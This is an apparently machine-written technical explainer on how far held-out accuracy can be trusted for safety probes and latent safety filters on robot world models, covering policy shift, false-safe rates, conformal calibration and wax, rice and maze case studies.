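# How far held-out accuracy can be trusted for safety probes on learned world models

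## What a safety probe is and what its held-out accuracy measures

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a learned world model and predicts whether a safety condition holds, for example whether a robot has spilled something. Robotics researchers use such probes to trigger a correction before harm occurs. They usually grade a probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct on data kept out of training but drawn from the same source. That source is the data-collecting policy, meaning the rule or person whose actions produced the recordings. In use, the probe monitors a different policy, which may lead the robot into other situations or into the same ones at different rates. This change is called a policy shift. Elementary probability shows that a held-out score can be exactly right for the old policy yet give very little information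 about the probe's accuracy under the new one.

### World models, latent states and probes

A world model predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts on it. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits it into three components. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, which is a vector of numbers representing the situation. A transition model takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. A decoder turns latent states back into images so that people can look at the predictions, though some world models have no decoder.

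The latent state is a learned summary of past observations and may not match the physical state of the world. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. A latent state that is sufficient for a task can therefore lack information needed for safety.

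A safety predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the world, such as "candy has fallen out of the bag". To build a probe for it, researchers take recorded observations, have a person or a simulator label each one, encode them as latent states, and train a classifier on those states. The classifier is often very small. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a two-layer network with 16 hidden units for a simulated car whose latent state has 544 numbers. The network's output, l(z) for a latent state z, is positive for safe states and negative for failures. Other names for the classifier include failure classifier, margin function and safety evaluator.

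The training loss penalizes every safe observation whose l falls below a small positive margin and every unsafe one whose l rises above the matching negative margin. It averages the penalty over the safe and unsafe observations separately, so a rare unsafe class counts as much as the common safe class during training. Plain held-out accuracy weights every observation equally, so the common safe class counts for more.

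### From a probe to a latent safety filter

By the time a probe detects a spill, the candy is on the table. Nakamura and colleagues wanted to intervene earlier, at the moment when a spill becomes unavoidable. They borrowed Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can no longer escape failure, and applied it to latent states. Their value function V satisfies

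V(z) = min { l(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the latent state that the transition model predicts after action a, and E averages over its predictions if they are random. Leaving randomness aside, V(z) is the lowest value that l will take from now on if the robot always picks the best action open to it. A negative V means, in the gloss of *When World Models Lie* (2026), that the system will fail despite its best efforts.

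A latent safety filter uses V to supervise any other controller. The controller proposes an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and the filter computes V for that state. If V is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest V. In theory the threshold could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in a simulation with blocks and at 0.3 on a real arm, to leave room for error. Nobody can compute V exactly over hundreds of latent dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated it with reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions.

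The block simulation shows the difference between l and V. A robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one unsafe recording, V turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but l turned negative only at step 28, after they had fallen. In a separate test, a real arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately poor controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it.

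The equation uses l at every future step, so if the probe gives a high value to a state that is really a failure, V rises along the path that leads there, and the maximum over actions favors that path. A false alarm, by contrast, only causes an unnecessary intervention.

The probe's held-out accuracy also does not test the filter's transition model. Researchers compute that accuracy on encodings of real observations, whereas the filter mostly works on latent states that the transition model has predicted. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced the Skittles with M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer, the filter failed to prevent spills from two of the three varieties. They suspect that the encoder could place similar-looking bags close together, but that the small training set gave the transition model no basis for predicting how a stiffer bag moves.

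Tabbara and colleagues found no dependable link between probe quality and filter quality. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid puts an apple in a bowl and fails if its hand touches the bowl. They built probes on two versions of the same pretrained vision model, DINOv2. The probe's output correlated with the failure labels at 0.770 when it used the full grid of image features and at 0.451 when it used a single summary vector. When the filter relied on the value function alone, the version with the better probe averaged more violating states per episode than the other (3.52 against 1.28). It averaged fewer (1.86 against 3.64) when the filter also used the transition model to look one step ahead.

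### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the false-safe rate

Suppose a careful policy collected the data, so only 100 of the 100,000 held-out states are unsafe. The probe misses 40 of those and raises 60 false alarms among the 99,900 safe states. That is 100 errors, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A rule that outputs "safe" for every state also makes 100 errors, so it has the same accuracy.

The false-safe rate, the share of unsafe states labeled safe, distinguishes the probe (40%) from the constant rule (100%). So does balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states. The probe scores 99.94% on safe states and 60% on unsafe ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 80%, compared with 50% for the constant rule. But balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a probe makes. A probe that caught every unsafe state but raised false alarms on 40% of the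 safe ones would also score about 80%, even though false alarms are less dangerous than missed unsafe states. Tabbara and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting accuracy on failure and non-failure states separately.

Now suppose that 5% of the states visited under a riskier policy are unsafe, and that the probe's error rates within each class are unchanged.

| | Data-collecting policy | New policy |
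|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of visited states | 0.1% | 5% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy of the rule "always safe" | 99.9% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy of the probe | 80% | 80% |
| False-safe rate of the probe | 40% | 40% |
| Missed violations per 10,000 visits | 4 | 200 |
| Chance that an output of "safe" is wrong | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 48 |

Accuracy falls by two points, which would alarm hardly anyone. Missed violations rise fiftyfold.

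The published figures for the simulated car show a milder version of the same effect. Nakamura and colleagues compared two filters, one given the car's true position and one given images. They checked the sign of V against an exact solution over the whole state space, where 22% of states are unsafe. The true-position filter scored slightly higher on both accuracy (98.0% against 97.6%) and F1, a common summary of precision and recall (0.987 against 0.984). But its false-safe rate, worked out from the same table, is about 5%, against about 1.4% for the image-based filter.

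### The old error, reweighted

The table above follows from a general identity. Write p_old(x) for the frequency with which the data-collecting policy visits state x, p_new(x) for the frequency under the new policy, and e(x) for the chance that the probe errs in state x. Then

new error = Σ p_new(x) · e(x) = Σ p_old(x) · w(x) · e(x), with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

The new error is the old error with each state weighted by w, the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses the same ratio to estimate a new policy's rewards from an old policy's data, a form of importance sampling. In the example, w is 50 for unsafe states (5% over 0.1%) and about 0.95 for safe ones, so the new error is 50 × 0.04% plus 0.95 × 0.06%, or roughly 2.06%.

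The identity assumes that only the visits change. A state that was unsafe before is unsafe still, an assumption that statisticians call covariate shift.

It follows that if w(x) is at most W in every state, the new error is at most W times the old one. In the example, that is 50 × 0.1%, or 5%. The true error is lower because the false alarms did not become more frequent. For missed violations alone, the bound is 50 × 4 = 200 per 10,000 visits, which is exact because every missed state became fifty times as frequent.

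All of this requires W to be finite. If the new policy reaches a state that the old policy never visited, p_old(x) is zero there and the ratio is not finite. The held-out data don't include that state, so no multiple of the held-out error covers it. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, call the requirement sufficient support, meaning that the old distribution must have at least some fixed positive density wherever the new one has any. Without it, more data from the old distribution do not give a consistent estimate of the new error unless we make further assumptions. Thin support also causes trouble, because a few heavily weighted states then dominate the estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) identifies high variance as the main difficulty when the ratio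 has no upper limit.

Johansson and colleagues give a small example in which a square is cut into four quadrants and the correct label depends only on whether a point lies in the upper or the lower half. All the old data come from the upper left and the lower right, so a classifier that looks only at height gets every old point right, and so does one that looks only at left versus right. When the new data come from the upper right and the lower left, the height classifier is still always right, but the left-right classifier is always wrong. Both score perfectly on held-out data from the old quadrants, however many points there are, so held-out accuracy can't show which one will fail.

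Sequences of actions have a simpler condition that can often be checked by hand. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) requires that the new policy's probability of an action, divided by the old policy's, stay finite in every state, so the new policy must never take an action that the old one would never have taken in the same state. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by training a world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter was too cautious because it classified states as unsafe if a right turn was the only way to avoid the obstacle. The M&M example shows that errors outside the data can also lead to too little caution.

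The ratio also has to refer to states of the world, not latent states. Suppose an encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same z, and the probe outputs "safe" for z. If the old policy visited the safe state 99 times as often as the unsafe one, the probe errs there 1% of the time. Under a new policy that visits the two equally often, it errs half the time, even if z occurs as often as before. Johansson and colleagues prove more generally that covariate shift can hold for the inputs and fail for a representation of them, unless the representation is invertible. Monitoring only how often each latent state occurs could therefore miss the shift entirely.

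### Three ways the visits can change

Unsafe states can become more frequent while the mix of unsafe states stays the same, as in the table. The error rates within each class then don't change, so the false-safe rate, the false-alarm rate and the new share of unsafe states are enough to calculate the new accuracy.

The mix of unsafe states can change even if their overall share does not. Suppose that an object has fallen over in 60 of the example's 100 unsafe states and has only begun to slip in the other 40, and that the probe catches every fall but no slips. A new policy that handles objects more gently might produce only slips. The false-safe rate would then rise from 40% to 100%, even if unsafe states still made up 0.1% of visits. A single average over unsafe states cannot reveal this risk, but a breakdown by type of failure could. The problem is likely to occur in near-violation states,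 which lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, because a cautious demonstrator rarely goes near that boundary and classifiers tend to be least reliable there.

The new policy may also reach regions that the training data do not cover. Coverage means how densely the training data fill a region of states and actions, and a state is out-of-distribution when it lies in a region with little or no coverage. In such regions, the ratio of deployment density to training density is unbounded, and held-out accuracy does not measure how well the probe works. One change of policy can easily cause all of these shifts at once, and a drop in accuracy after deployment does not show which of them was responsible.

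### How many unsafe examples a claim requires

Even with no distribution shift, demonstrating a small false-safe rate takes many unsafe examples. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent unsafe examples is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives the 95% upper limit on the rate when no misses are seen, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for n above about 30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact form for drug trials in which no patient had an adverse event, and repeat an older warning that zero false negatives in a small diagnostic study can lead to unreasonable optimism.

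A perfect record on 100 unsafe states, then, shows only that the false-safe rate is below about 3%. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) design warning systems for drivers and robots. They note that detecting 30 dangers out of 30 does not prove a false-safe rate under 5%; the formula puts the limit at 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 unsafe examples with no misses. In the example, one state in a thousand is unsafe, so a tester would have to collect about 3 million states from the data-collecting policy to find that many. A single miss raises the requirement to roughly 4,700 unsafe examples.

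The formula requires the number of independent examples, and consecutive frames of a recording are far from independent. Nakamura and colleagues recorded their arm at 15 images a second, so candy that lies on the table for ten seconds produces 150 unsafe frames of a single spill. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) describes the problem formally. When data come as whole trajectories, the covariances between time steps do not cancel, and they can inflate the variance of an average. It is therefore safer to count episodes than frames. Nakamura and colleagues collected 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. Even if they had used all 150 for testing and the probe had made no errors, a false-safe rate of 2% would still have been possible.

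The labels also limit what held-out accuracy can measure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly investigators looked whenever they report a count of zero. People labeled the Skittles data by marking apparent failures by hand, so the test set would not include a failure that the cameras did not show.

### Conformal calibration

One can also choose an acceptable false-safe rate δ first and then find a threshold that achieves it, which is called conformal calibration. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes the procedure for latent safety filters. It gives each of n held-out unsafe examples a danger score, such as −l, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down to a whole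 number. The filter accepts an action only if its score is below the threshold.

With 99 unsafe examples and δ = 5%, k is 5. The probe misses a new unsafe example only if the example scores lower than the fifth-lowest of the 99, which puts it among the lowest five of all 100. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the others, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 100.

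The exact term for "nothing distinguishes" is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines random variables as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. In Luo and colleagues' driving example, the calibration snippets each come from a different scene, and any one test snippet is exchangeable with them, even though test snippets from the same drive are correlated with each other. Mootz and colleagues take one unsafe action per episode for calibration, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) scores entire trajectories.

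The same bound holds for a poor probe as for a good one, but the poor probe raises more false alarms. Its threshold has to be low enough to catch unsafe examples with low scores, so the filter also refuses every safe state that scores at or above that threshold. In the limit, the filter refuses everything and meets any bound.

Conformal calibration needs at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe examples, or 999 for a rate of 0.1%. The previous calculation required 3,000, but the two numbers support different claims. The conformal bound is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the draw of the calibration set. The true rate for a single calibration set can be higher, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* uses the known result that it follows a Beta distribution. With 999 examples and the threshold at the lowest score, the false-safe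 rate averages 0.1%, but in one calibration out of twenty it exceeds 0.3%, which matches the 3/n rule. Luo and colleagues add that the bound applies to each test example separately, so failures may come in clusters. This matters little to an individual driver, who will probably never meet two collisions, but it might matter to the operator of a large fleet.

Policy shift breaks exchangeability because the calibration examples come from the old policy and the new example does not, so the new example's rank among them is no longer random. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, observe that deployment often violates the assumption, and they develop weighted versions of conformal prediction that lose less coverage when the data drift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration score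 with the ratio w(x) from above, so the ratio must again be known and finite. Another variant, adaptive conformal inference, guarantees coverage only as a long-run average.

Even the weighted version assumes that the new distribution was fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this ordinary covariate shift from feedback covariate shift, in which the test distribution depends on the training data. A robot that plans with its world model faces feedback covariate shift. Wang and colleagues note that optimization tends to favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A planner that keeps proposing actions until one passes the filter is in effect searching for unsafe actions that the filter misses. Calibration on actions not selected this way gives no bound for the actions the planner selects.

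### Where a miss comes from

When a probe labels an unsafe state safe, the fault can lie in any of three places, and each calls for a different repair.

The observation may lack the information a probe needs. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot see where the Skittles sit inside the bag. If a safe and an unsafe arrangement produce identical images and sensor readings, no encoder or probe can tell them apart, and only another sensor or a longer history of observations can help.

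The encoder may also have dropped the information, so that two different images lead to the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues prove that any filter using only the latent state and the action then gives the same answer in both situations. If the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong in at least one of them. More labels or a larger classifier cannot change that, but a second encoder trained on the same images might. Information is easily lost this way because encoders usually learn by predicting the next latent state, and Mootz and colleagues cite work showing that an encoder can do this well while keeping only features that are irrelevant for control.

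The remaining possibility is that the latent state contains the distinction but the probe has not learned it correctly, either because it was trained on too few unsafe examples or because the boundary is too complex for a small network. This fault is the easiest to fix because the world model doesn't need to change.

Held-out accuracy counts all of these as the same error. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent state, accuracy will also barely drop when the data-collecting policy rarely visited the unsafe one. Telling the causes apart requires additional classifiers. If a classifier trained on the raw images succeeds where the probe fails, the images contained the information. If a larger classifier trained on the same latent states also succeeds, the encoder kept the information and the original probe failed to extract it. Failure of the larger classifier is less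 conclusive, because a better one might still find the distinction.

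## Melting wax and pouring rice: good probe scores, failed safeguards

A safety probe can score well on held-out data and still fail to protect a robot, even without a policy shift. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed this with a robot arm on two kitchen tasks in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one, the arm heats wax, and a color camera doesn't show the temperature, which determines whether the wax is safe. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the current observations leave the safety condition uncertain. In the other, the arm pours rice. A spill is obvious once it has happened, but the images beforehand don't show whether it will. They call this a prediction gap.

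### The two tasks

In the wax task, the arm grips a pan of wax and holds it over a hot plate. The danger is overheating, and the right response is to lift the pan. A color camera and a thermal camera record the scene. The labels come from the thermal images, where a pixel intensity above 0.75 means "unsafe". People steered the arm by remote control to make 180 recordings, some safe and some unsafe. Kim and colleagues used 140 of them to train the world models and 40 to evaluate them. Since wax melts slowly, they kept only three frames per second.

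The wax models follow Dreamer, a recurrent design whose latent state summarizes the current image and earlier images and actions. One model received only color images, and another received color and thermal images. For each model, Kim and colleagues built a latent safety filter of the kind described above, with an intervention threshold of 0.3.

In the rice task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be full or empty. The same tilt can spill rice from a full bottle but is harmless with an empty one. The camera cannot show what is inside, but a touch sensor called GelSight, a soft pad with a small camera behind it, provides information about the contents. The dataset has 650 recordings, labeled for spills.

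The rice safeguard is simpler than the wax filter and has no value function. A controller trained on demonstrations proposes 16 actions, about one second of motion. The world model predicts eight latent states along the way, and a probe gives each a probability of failure. If all eight probabilities are below a threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the sequence and plans again. Otherwise the arm stops.

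### What a camera image reveals about the wax

Kim and colleagues first tested how well a linear probe could identify overheated wax from a single color image. The probe only takes a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. Its accuracy was 0.870, but its balanced accuracy was 0.626, where guessing gives 0.5. If most of the images were safe, these two figures mean that the probe caught only between 25% and 38% of the unsafe ones.

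They also estimated mutual information, the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. Write Y for the label and X for the encoded image. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the image. If 10% of states are unsafe, it is 0.325 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the image, so

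I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Counting labels gives the first term. The second depends on the true probability of danger for each image, which nobody knows, so the probe's estimated probability has to stand in for it. The probe's average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label) equals H(Y|X) plus a penalty for every way in which its estimates depart from the truth. That penalty is never negative, which means that

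I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − average log loss.

An overconfident probe has a needlessly high loss, which weakens the bound, so Kim and colleagues first adjusted the probe's confidence on separate data. They then divided the bound by H(Y) to get a normalized score, where 0 means that the probe extracted nothing useful from the image and 1 means that the image fully determines the label. The color camera scored 0.221.

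This score separated the sensors more sharply than accuracy did. The clearest figures come from a simulated version of the wax task, in which a vehicle heats up on a hot patch and cools elsewhere. Thermal images show the vehicle's heat directly, while color images show burn marks only after it has left the patch.

| Linear probe in the simulation | Color image | Thermal image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
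| Accuracy | 0.864 | 0.982 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.738 | 0.966 | 0.23 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.182 | 0.909 | 0.73 |

One reason is that about 28% of the simulated states are unsafe, so always answering "safe" is already about 72% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this, but its gap is still much smaller than the information gap. The other reason is that information does not grow in proportion to accuracy. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, an answer that is right 74% of the time removes only 17% of the uncertainty, while one that is right 96.6% of the time removes 79%. A sensor can therefore do much better than guessing and still leave most of the uncertainty.

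The method gives only a lower bound on the information in the image, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, analyzed the same bound and tested it on a speech model. In the model's later layers, linear probes recovered less information about spoken words than more flexible classifiers did, because a weighted sum could not extract some of it. Choi and colleagues also proved that accuracy constrains the information estimate only loosely. For the wax, there is a physical reason to expect a low score, since a color camera doesn't measure temperature and melting becomes visible late.

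The wax figures also rest on very little data. The probe used 40 recordings, split 80/10/10 into training, calibration and test sets, so the test set had only about four. Even zero misses on four independent episodes would be compatible with a false-safe rate of 53%, by the formula given earlier. The large gap between the sensors is more credible than the second decimal of any score.

### Why the robot did not lift the pan

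The filter can use more than one image, because the latent state also carries history. After five time steps, the color-only model missed almost no unsafe states, but it wrongly classified 13.1% of all states as unsafe. Kim and colleagues then tested prediction by giving each model five steps of history and the next 16 actions, with no further images. The table below shows their results for the real wax. The last three rows are calculated from the first four.

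| 16-step predictions | Color only | Color and thermal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, predicted safe | 75.1% | 89.4% |
| Safe, predicted unsafe | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| Unsafe, predicted safe | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Unsafe, predicted unsafe | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| False-safe rate | 19% | 20% |
| F1 with "safe" as the target class | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| F1 with "unsafe" as the target class | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Kim and colleagues report the F1 score with "safe" as the target, and the color-only model's score of 0.90 looks adequate. The same predictions score 0.50 when "unsafe" is the target.

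The cases on which the two models disagree isolate the effect of the thermal camera. Both models were evaluated on the same data, so the table puts bounds on how often each kind of disagreement occurred. In at least 14.4% of all cases, the color-only model raised a false alarm and the two-sensor model was right. Truly unsafe cases on which the models disagreed make up at most 3.9% of the total. More than three quarters of the disagreements are therefore false alarms by the color-only model. The thermal camera did not reduce missed failures at this horizon.

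A filter with many false alarms can be unsafe as well as annoying. On the real arm, the color-only filter lifted the pan in only 3 of 20 trials (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 39%). The filter tended to intervene early, at an average pixel intensity of 0.587, well below the danger mark of 0.75. The trials failed because the fallback policy had not learned to lift the pan.

False alarms can steer the fallback policy away from safety because it chooses the action with the highest V. When Kim and colleagues decoded the color-only model's predictions for a lift, the images correctly showed the pan rising, but the probe classified the predicted states as failures. Those false alarms lowered V along the only path out of danger, so the fallback policy avoided it.

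The simulated vehicle had a related problem. Its color images show overheating, as burn marks, only after it leaves the hot patch. The color-only safety policy therefore stopped on the patch, and the vehicle overheated. With thermal images, the policy accelerated off the patch in time.

The 85% depends partly on the probe itself, because each trial ended either with a safe lift or when the probe's output fell below zero. In a trial without a lift, the filter failed to keep that output above zero, but the wax didn't necessarily overheat.

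### Training with a sensor that the robot will not have

The obvious fix is to mount a thermal camera on the robot, but Kim and colleagues also looked for one that needs the camera only during training. Dreamer models learn partly by reconstructing their input images from the latent state. The third wax model received only color images but had to reconstruct both the color and the thermal image.

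The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, but the other filter succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The normalized information score of this model's encoder was only 0.15, no better than the 0.221 of the model whose filter failed, so choosing by this score would not have favored the model whose filter worked.

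The score stayed low because it is computed from single color images, which contain no temperature information for any training objective to recover. The benefit appeared in the latent state and the predictions. After five steps of history, wrong "unsafe" classifications fell from 13.1% to 7.7% of all states, and the F1 score for 16-step predictions (with "safe" as the target) rose from 0.90 to 0.94. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned relative facts, such as that lifting makes things safer, without being able to estimate the absolute temperature. This would also explain why the filter with thermal input consistently intervened just before the danger mark, while the one trained with thermal images but running on color alone intervened at widely scattered temperatures, often too early.

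Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for this kind of training in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*. They simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They then trained world models to take touch signals as input, predict them, or do both, and tested whether a linear probe could recover the stiffness. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in stiffness that the probe explains.

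A model that received touch but never had to predict it scored −0.01, no better than guessing. A model that predicted touch without receiving it scored 0.43, and one that did both scored 0.50. Recordings of a real robot gave a similar result for contact force. A model that received force readings but only predicted future latent states scored below zero, while an untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91, so training had made the force information unreadable to the probe. A model that received force and also had to predict it scored 0.88. Unlike the wax model, the real-robot models needed force as an input too, because predicting it from images alone did not make it readable.

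Tan and colleagues also found that the quantities a probe can read from a model can differ from those the model's predictions depend on. In one model, a probe recovered drag almost perfectly from gliding objects, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther. In another case, drag was hard to read from the latent state, but the predicted glides shortened with drag at close to the correct rate. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence of how well a safety filter will work, even when the probe can easily read the right quantity.

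Other researchers have used extra information during training to improve safety directly. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a second world model on the full state of a simulator, aligned the ordinary model's latent states with it, and discarded the second model before deployment. In safety benchmarks, their agents were safer and more successful than those trained with earlier methods. They also proved that an agent planning from partial observations tends to underestimate future risk, whereas the color-only wax model mostly overestimated it. The theorem is about optimal values in a known environment, while the wax model's alarms came from imperfect learning. A designer has to allow for both kinds of error.

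The method also helps robots complete ordinary tasks. In *PredTac*, Fan and Guo (2026) trained a network to infer touch from a wrist camera and the robot's joint readings, then gave its estimates to the controller in place of a touch sensor. Across three real tasks with 30 trials each, the mean success rate was 70.0%, compared with 21.1% for the camera alone and 72.2% with a real sensor. A review, *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), also describes consistent gains when controllers learn to predict touch during training, with no added overhead in use. These figures count completed tasks, so they don't show how often such a robot would miss a danger.

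### Recognizing a spill and predicting one

In the rice task, by contrast, the probe recognized spills in the recordings with an accuracy of 0.994, but the safeguard performed poorly. When Kim and colleagues gave the camera-only world model action sequences that had caused spills, it assigned more than half of them a failure probability below 0.2.

The two results are compatible because they concern different moments. The probe's test includes images with rice already outside the bottle, which are easy to recognize. The safeguard has to decide before the pour, when a full bottle and an empty one look the same, so the model has no evidence about what is inside. Unfamiliar inputs are an unlikely explanation for the failure, because Kim and colleagues trained the safeguard's own probe on predicted latent states, the kind it receives in use.

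Better training on the same images could not have closed this gap. Suppose nine out of ten pours that look alike are harmless. Then the correct failure probability for each is 10%, even for the one that spills, so a threshold of 0.5 misses every spill. A held-out test that measures only whether the probe recognizes a spill already visible cannot detect this problem, however many images it contains. The test has to start before the failure, supply the planned actions, and compare the predicted outcome with what happened.

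Kim and colleagues dealt with the gap by using conformal calibration to lower the threshold. They collected 50 more recordings and accepted that up to 12% of spill-causing action sequences could pass the check. For each recording with a spill, they noted the highest failure probability the model predicted during the action sequence that caused it. The resulting threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch sensing and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so a camera-only robot had to stop whenever the predicted risk reached 2%.

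With these thresholds, spills stayed near the target for both models, but the camera-only safeguard let 18% of harmless pours with an empty bottle proceed, compared with 60% with touch sensing. Mootz and colleagues describe this trade-off. When full and empty bottles look alike, a threshold low enough to stop pours from full bottles also stops most pours from empty ones.

The 12% is an average over calibration sets. Even if all 50 recordings contained a spill, the true rate would exceed about 20% in one calibration out of twenty, and with fewer spills the rate would be even less certain. The risk per bottle can be higher if the controller keeps proposing pours after a stop, because a full bottle then gets several chances to pass.

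## A block moved in a maze: testing with matched safe and unsafe scenes

In the wax and rice tasks, the camera did not capture the information the robot needed. An encoder can also lose information when it compresses an image that does show the danger. Mootz and colleagues built a simulated maze in which the encoder loses information about a visible obstacle, yet the resulting safety filter still met its target for missed hazards. They exposed the fault with pairs of scenes that differ only in the obstacle's position.

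### The maze and the three designs

A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with seven open cells. In each episode, the simulator puts a block in one of those cells at random. The encoder receives the current and previous camera images, each 64 by 64 pixels, and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. Each action is five short pushes on the ball. The filter checks each action in advance, and if it rejects one, the ball brakes.

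A hazard is an action that leads to contact with a wall or the block, either while the ball is being pushed or while it brakes afterward, so the label includes actions that leave the ball moving too fast to stop in time. A policy that chose actions at random collected the data over 3,000 episodes of 60 actions each, and 16.8% of the resulting transitions were hazards. Mootz and colleagues used 1,600 episodes for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing.

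All three designs use a safety probe that takes a latent state and a proposed action and gives the action a danger score. In the frozen design, the world model learns without safety labels, and the probe then learns from the world model's latent states. In the joint design, the world model also learns to predict the safety labels, so the labels can influence what its encoder keeps. In the separate design, a second encoder learns from the images and safety labels alone and produces a latent state of 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the world model. The planner uses the original world model in every case.

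### Scene pairs

To make each pair of scenes, Mootz and colleagues fixed the ball's position and velocity, the goal and the action, then simulated the action with the block in two different cells. They kept the pair if the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other, and if braking immediately would have avoided contact in both. They drew 600 pairs at random from 1,794 candidates. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

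Matched scene pairs target near-violation states, because moving a single object changes the correct answer. A random held-out split is unlikely to contain such pairs, because the block stays in one place throughout an episode and two episodes rarely share the same position, velocity and action. The held-out data do include hazards caused by the block, but a filter can refuse many of those without detecting the block, for example because the ball is moving fast. The ball moves equally fast in both scenes of a pair, so a filter that relies on speed gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong.

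Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the same idea in language research. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, they made small edits to test examples from ten datasets to change the correct answer, such as rewording a negative film review to make it positive. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the original test sets. They argued that a random split gives the training and test data the same gaps, so a crude rule that works on one also works on the other. They also advised against choosing edits based on a model's mistakes, since the test would then reflect that model's quirks. The maze pairs follow this advice because the simulator's labels determined which pairs to keep.

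Gardner and colleagues add that such tests can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is correct. A filter that separates every maze pair might still miss a block of another color, or two blocks at once. The share of separated pairs also doesn't estimate how often a filter will fail in use, because no policy visits these scenes in the proportions used in the test.

### A 2% miss rate that hides the block

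Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration to give each filter the same target, a 2% chance of accepting a hazard. Of the 600 calibration episodes, 598 contained a hazard that immediate braking would have prevented, and they used one such hazard from each. With n = 598 and δ = 0.02, δ(n + 1) = 11.98, which rounds down to 11, so the threshold is the 11th smallest danger score. A new hazard has about a 1.8% chance (11 in 599) of scoring below it.

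The table shows the results on test data. The balanced accuracy is calculated from the rates for all hazards and safe actions.

| | Frozen | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 83% | 91% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |

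All three filters met the target to within sampling error. But the frozen filter accepted 15.3% of block hazards, which are unsafe actions that would have been safe without the block. Its acceptance rate across all hazards could be as low as 1.8% only because block hazards are rare. If they made up more than about 12% of all hazards, those errors alone would push the overall rate above 1.8%.

This is a measured example of the changing mix of unsafe states described earlier. If half of all hazards came from the block, the frozen filter would accept at least 7.7% of hazards, about four times the calibrated level.

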